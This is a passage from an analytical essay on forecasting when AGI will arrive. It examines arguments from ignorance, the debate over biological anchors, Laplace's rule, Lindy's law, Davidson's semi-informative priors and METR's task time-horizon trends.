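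Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He thinks people had used it for years about AI timelines, going from "nobody knows when" to "not soon". He isn't sure how Cowen's argument is supposed to work, so he tries three reconstructions.

1. *The base rate is low.* Things hardly ever kill all of humanity, so it would take strong arguments to raise the estimate, and uncertainty means that there are none. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on the comparison. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming killed everyone, but on the dozen or so occasions when a more intelligent human species appeared, he says, it wiped out its predecessor.
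2. *There are many possibilities.* If extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its chance is 1%. Alexander imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could make it less dangerous by thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit.
3. *Nobody has proved it.* On this reading, a danger that nobody can prove counts as zero, which is the mistake the doctors made about the coronavirus.

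The same replies apply to arguments about dates. Whether someone expects AGI late or early depends on whether they compare it with fusion power or with the Math Olympiad gold medal. Dividing the future into a hundred possible years makes each one look unlikely, but dividing it into five periods wouldn't. A date can also be right even if nobody can prove it.

The reconstructions are only partly fair to Cowen, who was writing about what AI would do to the world and whether to go ahead with it, not about when it would arrive. Cowen expected AI to upset most existing arrangements and didn't claim that all would certainly be well. All three reconstructions also leave out the essay's argument that how everything might collapse is easier to describe than how it might hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough will tend to become pessimists whether or not they should. By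 Bayes' rule, a vivid story of ruin is weak evidence if people would have come up with it anyway.

That is a reasonable point, and it applies equally to vivid stories about AGI arriving next year. But it only removes evidence, which leaves forecasters with whatever probability they had before hearing the stories, and Cowen doesn't give one. Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%, and he is right that either figure would need a reason.

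He thinks that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should fall back on a probability of 50%, but this doesn't work for dates. A forecaster who gave 50% each to "AGI will arrive before 2030", "AGI will arrive in the 2030s" and "AGI will arrive in the 2040s" would be assigning a total of 150% to three statements of which at most one can be true.

### The same test for an early date

Nobody can show that AGI won't arrive tomorrow. To argue from this for an early date, a forecaster has to assume that something that could happen at any time will probably happen soon. A twenty-sided die shows why this doesn't follow. Someone who keeps rolling until it lands on 1 could always succeed on the next roll, but has only a 5% chance each time and needs 14 rolls for a better than even chance. The roller's expectations are the same before the last roll as before the first, so someone who doesn't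 feel any closer to the end may be one roll away.

Saying that you can't rule something out shows only that its probability is above zero. Yudkowsky sharply criticizes this kind of reasoning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with partly invented opponents, where he insists on distinguishing possibility from probability. For example, anyone can ask what would happen if aliens made a dropped phone rise into the air, but the phone will still fall.

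Humbali, one of the opponents, believes that general self-doubt should lead someone who expects AGI early to expect it later, because a more spread-out forecast is humbler. Yudkowsky answers that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away would be even more spread out, yet it would imply roughly 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Knowing that a forecast might be wrong doesn't show whether it is too early or too late, so general self-doubt is no reason to move it in either direction.

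The argument that experts were surprised before, and so will be again, at least starts from evidence. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion that Yudkowsky started, gives an example. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the largest AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. A forecast published two years earlier had predicted billion-dollar runs in 2025. One participant concluded that most of the world had massively underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

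But this argument works only if the surprises keep coming in the same direction. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass people, so forecasters can also be surprised by how slow AI is. A surprise may also come partly from misjudging the task. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that the first impressive feats in a field tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress toward AGI and a lot about how far a program could get in chess without general intelligence.

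#### Benson-Tilsen on near dates

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reviewed several arguments for near dates and judged that they claimed more than their evidence supported. One was that the old obstacles have gone, so AGI could come at any time. Benson-Tilsen replied that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it, and that engineers have to know how to build one that does. Daniel Kokotajlo had offered animal breeding as a counterexample, since breeders succeed without understanding genes. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders choose among genes that evolution has already refined, and that AI developers have nothing similar to start from. The claim about AI developers is probably too strong, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

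Other people think AGI needs just one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play (training a system against copies of itself). They may then count the problem as solved once researchers publish some version of that ingredient. Benson-Tilsen objects that the same category can contain both weak and powerful versions of an idea. For example, the self-play that programs use to learn board games is much narrower than the competition between animals that eventually produced human brains.

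Fluent language can also be a misleading sign of AGI. A person who writes sensibly about advanced mathematics can almost certainly apply it to new cases, because people rarely learn to write about it without learning to use it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for language models, which learn from far more text than any person could read. In each of these examples, the supposed sign of AGI could easily appear while AGI was still far away, so its likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than it seems.

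Weak arguments for an early date don't establish a late one, however. Benson-Tilsen also estimated when AI would affect the world in the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. The estimate was a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075, though Benson-Tilsen admitted to having almost no idea how much more understanding it would take. The low near-term figure rests on a judgment that some essential ideas are missing, and in particular that a language model's concepts come mostly from its data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude counts heavily against the judgment about data, since nobody had written down such a proof for Claude to learn.

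### The consistency charge against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wrote the 2021 dialogue to attack a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had used estimates of the brain's computation to put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. He objects that nobody can time AGI this way, because the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to build minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters would need all three but can plot only the first.

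Yet Yudkowsky also objects that Cotra's date is too late. In the dialogue, a character representing Open Philanthropy, the foundation that commissioned the forecast, tells him to choose. If Cotra's method of building AI would work, it sets a rough latest date, and better methods could bring AGI sooner. If it might not work, nobody can tell whether the forecast is too early or too late. Yudkowsky, who wrote both parts, admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates his two claims. He says that Cotra's method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, and that, on his own view of AI, her date is too late.

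His evidence for the second claim is that researchers look for cheaper methods and rarely lose what they have learned, so the cost of building AGI should keep falling. Alexander, reviewing the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022), points out that new paradigms could mean a later date as well as an earlier one, since AGI may depend on an insight that takes decades to find or on a method that needs even more computing power than deep learning. Yudkowsky treats Hans Moravec's earlier forecast as an example of the same mistake, but Moravec had expected AGI too soon. Alexander also gives weight to Carl Shulman's view that new methods tend to appear once there is enough computing power to try them. That would make a forecast based on computing power more useful than Yudkowsky thinks.

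Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had allowed for new methods and that he used her calculation to put loose bounds on the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he finds the calculation useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He also thought it odd to be confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040, given that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade.

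But Karnofsky also argues from ignorance in his reply. He writes that most of his case against earlier dates would be a lack of strong arguments for them "plus a nontrivial burden of proof". A burden of proof decides who wins a debate when nobody has good evidence, but a forecaster can use it only as a prior, and Karnofsky needs some reason to give earlier dates a low prior probability.

The dispute resurfaced in the 2025 discussion. Yudkowsky summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and said he had told people who insisted on hearing which way her timeline was wrong that it was too long. A critic in the same discussion replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates himself. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030 (not entirely seriously, according to Alexander). In December 2022 he had written that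 a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. The critic also thought he had been much harder on late forecasts than on early ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had disliked the title *AI 2027* too, but hadn't objected because he didn't expect objecting to make any difference. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues more broadly that he has repeatedly given dramatic and seemingly overconfident forecasts of when technologies would arrive.

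The charge of inconsistency holds against Yudkowsky's original position but not against his revised one. Someone can reject a forecasting method and still have other grounds for expecting an earlier date. Those grounds need their own support, though, and "nobody can time this" can't be one of them. Many forecasts have moved earlier since 2021, as one would expect if his view of AI were right. If that match was more than luck, people can know something useful about the timing.

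### Adding the missing premise

Most of these arguments are stronger with an added premise about how visible or how hard the last steps will be. "Experts see no path" is a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in the next few months if those experts are at the frontier and would probably notice one. But by 2026, some of them think they do see a path. One participant in the 2025 discussion noted that Anthropic officially expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027.

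In the second row of the table, the forecast rises from 20% to 50% when experts see a path. But this is based on experts seeing a path only 5% of the time when AGI is more than five years away. The confident predictions of Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky in the 1960s suggest that this figure is too low. If it is 15%, the forecast rises only to 25%.

The new-paradigm argument would support a late date if its defenders could show that several ideas are missing and that such ideas usually take decades. Shulman has a better argument for an early date than "it could come at any time". Developers have been increasing the computing power used for AI about four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history, so they are covering the range of amounts that AGI might need much faster than before. This raises the chance of reaching the right amount in any given year. Benson-Tilsen accepts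 the logic but thinks AGI also needs original ideas about intelligence, and the number of people who produce them has grown much more slowly. Evidence about how much past progress came from computing power and how much from new ideas could help settle this disagreement.

The arguments from hard work and silly mistakes are harder to defend, because researchers would probably keep struggling, and systems would keep making some mistakes, until just before advanced AI arrived. Saying "You can't rule it out" is useful only if someone also says how probable it is, and the phrase is then unnecessary.

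The arguments that survive rely on claimed knowledge of AI rather than on ignorance, such as that experts would notice the last steps or that two more breakthroughs are needed. Those claims may be wrong. Without such a claim, a forecaster who started at 20% has no reason to change that estimate, but still has to explain how they arrived at it.

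## Turning ignorance into probabilities

Mathematicians have proposed several ways to get a starting figure, such as the 20% in that example, from ignorance alone. Forecasters have applied most of them to AGI. The arithmetic is easy, but the result can be a 3%, 12%, 40% or 60% chance of AGI in the next ten years, depending on what the forecaster decides to count.

### Dividing up the possibilities

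The simplest method is the principle of indifference, which says to give every option the same probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them. It works for dice because the sides are alike. It also seems to justify the 50% that Alexander recommends in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* for a question nobody understands, such as "are bloxors greeblic?", but that figure depends on there being two options. Someone who found out that greeblic was one of ten colors would drop to something like 10% without having learned anything about bloxors.

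In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the problem arises even in geometry, where nothing is vague. Draw a circle around an equilateral triangle so that it passes through all three corners, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick it:

- Pick both ends at random on the circle, and the chance is 1/3. Measured from one end, the other has to land in the far third of the circle.
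- Pick a random distance from the center and draw the line at right angles to the radius there, and the chance is 1/2. Any line closer to the center than half the radius is long enough.
- Pick the middle of the line at random inside the circle, and the chance is 1/4. The middle has to fall within a smaller circle that has a quarter of the area.

Someone who knew how you picked the line could choose the right answer. Someone who knew only that you picked it "at random" couldn't.

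Dates have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2056, but has no idea when in that period. Also assume that computing power doubles twice a year for the first five years, while companies can still raise their spending quickly, and once every two and a half years after that. The number of researchers grows by 11% a year throughout.

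| The forecaster gives equal probability to each | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | End of 2041 | 33% |
| Doubling of computing power | End of 2031 | 60% |
| Hour of research | Late 2050 | 8% |

The medians differ by up to 19 years, although the forecaster is equally ignorant in every row. Choosing the doublings means assuming that computing power drives progress, and that going from one unit to two matters as much as going from a thousand to two thousand. These may be good assumptions, but they are claims about AI and don't follow from ignorance alone.

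### A die with an unknown number of sides

Another approach uses the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next short period if it hasn't happened yet. The simplest case is a constant rate, as when someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. If E is the average number of rolls needed, the first roll adds 1, and 95% of the time it fails and the roller starts over, so E = 1 + 0.95E, which gives 20 rolls. After every failure, the average remaining wait is still 20 rolls. The roller therefore knows that the estimate made just before the successful roll will be 19 rolls too high, but can't tell in advance which estimate that will be.

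If AGI research worked like this, and people knew the rate, seventy years without success wouldn't affect the forecast. But nobody knows how many sides the die has. Suppose someone draws it from a bag that holds a 4-sided, a 20-sided and a 100-sided die. Before the first roll, the chance of a 1 is 10%, and the average wait is 41 rolls. After twenty failures, it is almost certainly not the 4-sided die, and probably the 100-sided one. The chance of a 1 on the next roll has fallen to 2%, and the average wait has risen to 75 more rolls.

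The die hasn't changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that, quite generally, something that has lasted a long time can have a longer expected future even if its hazard rate is constant or rising, as long as people are uncertain how high the rate is. A long run of failures can therefore be evidence of a long wait ahead, but how strong that evidence is depends on which dice were in the bag.

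### Laplace's rule and the start date

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace filled the bag with every possible die. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that m more trials will fail after n already have, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

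m/(n + m + 1)

To use this for AGI, a forecaster has to decide when people started trying. The usual choice is 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Another reasonable choice is 2012, around when the current machine learning boom began.

| Start of the count | Years of failure by the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
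|---|---|---|---|
| Two thousand years ago | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2,001 |
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 71 |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 15 |
| 2017, the year of the transformer | 9 | 50% | 10 |

The start date accounts for all the differences in this table. *Forecasting thread AI timelines* includes two answers from one contributor that show how much it can matter. Counting from 1956, the contributor found a 25% chance of AGI within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. The contributor then assumed that the current boom's machine learning methods would be enough for AGI, and suggested that the middle half of the forecast might run from 2028 to 2045. Laplace's rule can't test that assumption, though it may be right.

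The length of a trial also affects the result. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years and want the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 67%, while the other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. For AGI, trial length hardly matters any more, since using daily instead of yearly trials since 1956 raises the ten-year probability only from 12.3% to 12.5%. It would have mattered a great deal in 1956, when the rule gave a 50% chance of success in the first trial, whether that trial lasted a day or a decade.

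Sevilla and Erdil looked for a version of Laplace's rule that doesn't depend on the unit of time. This requires treating a rate between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 a year and a rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as equally likely, and so on forever in both directions. Their version works well once an event has happened a few times. It gives a 56% chance of another very large earthquake in Chile in the next seven and a half years, based on the dates of 14 since 1906. Laplace's rule gives about 60%.

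But for an event that has never happened, the formula gives a zero chance that it ever will, because nothing rules out lower and lower rates. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd and fix it by, in effect, adding one imaginary success. The chance of the event in the next t years, after T years without it, then becomes t/(T + t). They warn that the fix makes low rates artificially unlikely, so it works badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait. AGI has never happened, so any probability this method gives for it depends on the imaginary success.

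### Lindy's law and Gott's argument

Under the repaired formula, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *x*/(*a* + *x*) of ending within the next *x* years. The same formula is behind Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians supposedly reckoned that a show would run for about as long again as it already had.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a famous argument for it in 1993. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It will end within x more years only if that share is more than a/(a + x), and the chance of this is 1 − a/(a + x), or x/(a + x). Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it an even chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. (This is weak support,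 since half of such forecasts should come true.)

*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who doesn't know the thing's age. In a world where everything lasts exactly 100 years, a visitor who arrives at random moments will find that half of all things have more life ahead than behind, as Gott's argument implies. But something that is 90 years old has only 10 years left, and Gott's formula gives it an even chance of lasting another 90.

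To make a prediction from a known age, a forecaster also needs to assume how common different lifespans are. The formula is correct if a lifespan of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. This assumption applies the principle of indifference again, with the options divided in another way.

The assumption does have some merit. When nobody knows whether a wait will last minutes or thousands of years, the time that has already passed is useful evidence. In May 2026 Alexander defended the assumption in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with the example of two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that erupted ten minutes ago. Someone who knew nothing else about geysers would still be right to expect the second to erupt much sooner. The formula gives the second an 86% chance of erupting in the next hour and the first about one chance in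 900 million.

Alexander was replying to people who expect AI progress to flatten soon because every exponential trend eventually does. If the current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old, so the chance of it ending within two years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* used the same rule to estimate the chance of a new method as important as the transformer within three years. The transformer was nine years old, so the chance was 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. The rule also applies to the search for AGI.

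| What the forecaster counts | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within ten years | Median date of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current trend in AI abilities, since 2019 | 7 years | 59% | 2033 |
| The time without a new method as big as the transformer, since 2017 | 9 years | 53% | 2035 |
| The time without a new method as big as deep learning, since 2010 | 16 years | 38% | 2042 |
| The search for AGI, since 1956 | 70 years | 12.5% | 2096 |

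People who expect AGI late can cite the median of 2096, while those who expect it early can argue that a big new method may be only a few years away, or that the current trend will probably last several more years. Alexander asks why anyone who treats AI as a mystery wouldn't use Lindy's law by default. Such a person could answer that they do, counting from 1956. The 59% is also ambiguous, because a trend can end by speeding up or slowing down.

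On the forum LessWrong, choosing between such comparisons is called "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's base rate with one of its own, and Alexander explains in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that neither side wins unless somebody argues that one comparison is better.

There is a good argument against using calendar years to forecast AGI. Gott's reasoning assumes that the present is an ordinary moment, but 2026 is hardly an ordinary year in AI research. If the number of researchers had always grown by 11% a year, half of all AI research would have taken place in the past seven years. Lindy's law, applied to research hours instead of years, gives an even chance of success by the time the total doubles, which would take another seven years. This moves the median from 2096 to 2033. The change is justified only if research hours are what matter, and it still treats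 a discovery that needs a thousand times as much research as no less likely than one that needs twice as much.

### When the path will become clear

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further they had to go, which is an easier question than when AGI will arrive. They compared this to predicting when an airplane will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

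They proposed a Pareto distribution, in which short waits are the most likely but very long ones remain possible. One version gives the chance that a wait which has already lasted a years will last more than x further years as

(a/(a + x))^α

where α determines how quickly the chance falls. Lindy's law is the case where α is 1.

They gave three reasons for this kind of distribution. The first is dimensional analysis. If the time already spent is the only length of time anyone knows, a forecast can depend only on the ratio of the future wait to that time. The second comes from stable distributions, a family of probability curves that keep their shape when independent quantities are added together. Most of them have the same kind of long tail. The third is the unknown die. If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, averaging over the possible rates can produce exactly this curve.

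These reasons support the general shape much better than any particular numbers. After 70 years without success, the chance of success in the next ten years is 6% if α is 0.5 and 23% if α is 2. The median wait is 210 years in the first case and 29 years in the second.

Even so, the shape of the distribution matters for planning. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), the announcement from Yudkowsky's research institute, emphasizes that it should lead people to put much more effort into plans for the near future than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a bell curve, would. A bell curve with a median wait of 70 years and a standard deviation of 25 gives less than a 1% chance of success in the next ten years, while Lindy's law with the same median gives 12.5%. Lindy's law also gives a 26% chance that the wait will last more than 200 years, which the bell curve practically excludes.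 Someone told only that the median is 70 years away could therefore be wrong about both the near and the distant future.

The model is harder to use in 2026 because some researchers at the frontier think they can already see the path to AGI. If they're right, the moment the model is meant to predict has already passed, and they can't use the model to estimate how much longer AGI will take. If they're wrong, that moment is still ahead, and AGI will arrive no sooner than it does.

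### Davidson's repair of Laplace's rule

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most detailed attempt to build a forecast this way. Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and then received only annual reports on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

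Applied to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule starts with probabilities that are too high. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same objection using the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003. The rule would have given the building a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year and, after 19 years without a collapse, a 1 in 21 chance of collapsing in the next year.

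In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, one critic asked whether 20% was too high. The scientists who planned the Dartmouth workshop had expected a significant advance on some of AI's problems in a single summer. And if AGI was ruled out before 2028, as the critic took Davidson to accept, Laplace's rule would give only about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's result. That calculation is correct, but the lower figure comes from knowing something about the years before 2028, not from Laplace's rule.

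The rule's starting point is also testable. In 1956, the rule would have given only a 1 in 71 chance that researchers would still have failed after 70 years. Someone who put the chance of success in the first year at 1 in 300 would have given that outcome an 81% chance. Seventy years of failure therefore favor the more cautious starting point by almost 60 to 1.

Davidson's repair lets the forecaster choose that starting point. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/F, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is

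m/(n + m + F − 1)

Setting F to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Setting it to 300, Davidson's central value for calendar years, gives 16/(64 + 16 + 299), or 4%, for AGI by 2036. A forecaster can also be more confident in the first estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a first estimate of 1 in 100. After a hundred failures, Davidson's preferred version lowers it to 1 in 200, while someone much surer of the first estimate lowers it only to 1 in 110.

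#### Where the first figure comes from

The first-trial chance affects the result more than any other input. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, looking at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. He favored a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything below 1 in 3,000 or above 1 in 50 would be hard to justify. The estimate therefore again depends on the choice of comparisons, though Davidson says so openly and shows how much that choice matters.

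He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system, rather than as a year. He used percentages because nobody knew even roughly how much effort AGI would take. When research or computing power grows quickly, many trials happen in a single year.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
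|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's central forecast was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. He gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He set the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

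Davidson also concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away, and this conclusion doesn't depend much on the weights. Someone who started at 1 in 1,000 would have expected 70 years of failure with 93% probability, and someone who started at 1 in 100 would have expected it with 59% probability. The likelihood ratio between them is only 1.6. A forecaster who gives a very low chance of AGI by 2036 must therefore have some other reason, such as having expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

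#### Faster growth

Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and that spending on computation would rise to $1 billion by then. Spending has probably grown much faster. Genewein and colleagues report 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware investment. At that rate, a developer who spent $10 million on training a system in 2020 would have reached about $1 billion in 2025, eleven years earlier than Davidson assumed.

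Faster growth in computing power raises the forecast by adding trials, but lowers it once those trials have failed. Suppose computing power grew as much in the six years to 2026 as Davidson expected it to grow in the sixteen years to 2036. Someone who knew in 2020 that growth would be this fast, and would stay this fast, should have raised the central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 15% to about 32%. But all the trials up to 2026 have failed, which reduces the chance for 2027 to 2036 to about 20% if the fast growth continues. The chance is about 9% if growth falls back to the pace Davidson expected, and zero by this method if computing power stops growing.

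Counting research has also become harder, because a forecaster now has to decide whether an AI that does research counts as a researcher. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any other scientific field, and that growth will speed up again once AI systems contribute. If METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a count that includes only people leaves out a large part of the effort.

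Davidson didn't think AGI research was literally a series of identical trials, so he also tried versions in which researchers had to reach several goals, sometimes in a fixed order. These gave AGI a lower chance in the first decades but similar results for 2036 because he made no assumption about how many goals researchers had already reached.

The more serious limitation is that the person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do. In 2021 this probably made the near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were plainly a long way from AGI. In 2026 it probably makes them too low, because someone who had heard only about budgets and staff numbers wouldn't know, for example, that an AI had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

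### Which forecasts the formulas exclude

The formulas make it hard to defend extreme forecasts by appealing to ignorance. If we count calendar years from 1956, Davidson's formula gives less than a 1% chance of AGI in the next ten years only if the chance in the first year of research was below about 1 in 920. Someone who accepted that figure in 1956 would have thought AGI more likely than not to take more than 900 years. Lindy's law gives more than a 90% chance of AGI in the next ten years only if the search began about a year ago. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or at 99%, needs to know something about AI that justifies it.

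The formulas also don't make it certain that AGI will ever arrive. Counted from 1956, Lindy's law gives a 7% chance that AGI still won't exist in a thousand years, and that figure would be higher if it allowed for the possibility that nobody can build it.

Between those extremes, ignorance is no reason to prefer 3% to 40%. Only strong new evidence can bring two such forecasts closer together. Suppose forecasters at 3% and 40% both see something ten times as probable if AGI is less than ten years away as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, they move to 24% and 87%. Both now think AGI within ten years is much more likely than they did before, but the first still thinks it probably won't happen, and the second is fairly confident that it will.

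## What trends can date and what they cannot

Measured trends are the most obvious source of such evidence. Researchers have tracked how fast AI is improving, and some of them read dates off the resulting graphs. To do this, a forecaster needs three numbers: the position of today's best AI on some scale, the speed at which it is climbing, and the destination, which is the point on the scale that corresponds to AGI. If P is the position, D the destination and T the time the position takes to double, the wait is

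T × log₂(D/P)

Suppose the best AI can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and nobody knows how long a task an AGI would have to manage. The number of doublings still to come is the base-2 logarithm of that unknown length divided by 40 hours.

| Task length needed | Doublings left | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
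| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |
| 1,000 working years | 15.6 | 62 months | 109 months |

Tasks that take one working year and 1,000 working years differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. Someone who can't say which length AGI requires is therefore unsure of the date by about 40 months if task length doubles every four months, and 70 if it doubles every seven. Being wrong by a factor of two about the current position on the trend shifts the date by only one doubling. The effect of a mistake about the doubling time depends on how many doublings remain. Confusing four months with seven shifts the date by six months if AGI needs month-long tasks, and by almost four years if it needs the longest tasks in the table.

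Kokotajlo cut the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster doubling rate. If no finite horizon is enough, the formula gives no date.

### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

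p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is one half. The other fitted number, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the AI reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 70 minutes or less.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since AIs are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon may not be able to do half of an experienced employee's 12-hour jobs. The professionals who were timed came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the project might have needed much less time. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always completed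 around a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then new, had a horizon of about an hour. A horizon of one working month was therefore 7.4 doublings away, and at seven months per doubling, models would reach it in mid-2029. METR predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

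METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released since | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. The same method now gave doubling times that differed by more than a factor of two, depending on the starting year. The trend reaches month-long tasks in late 2027 at 131 days per doubling, and around the end of 2026 at 89 days.

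The faster pace came partly from the new tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. This made the trend steeper although neither model had changed. Measuring progress in units of time may also have contributed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AIs, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023, so its successors could reach 30 minutes relatively easily.

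Plausible reasons to expect faster progress can also mislead. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had seemed to be fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August. Developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. They did increase it, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. The doubling time had fallen to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, so progress was faster than before but still much closer to the trend than to the expected jump.

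### Running out of tasks

By early 2026 METR was having trouble measuring where the newest models stood on the trend. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March it fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, which reduced the estimate to 12 hours and the interval to between 5.3 and 66. Even the corrected interval spans more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months.

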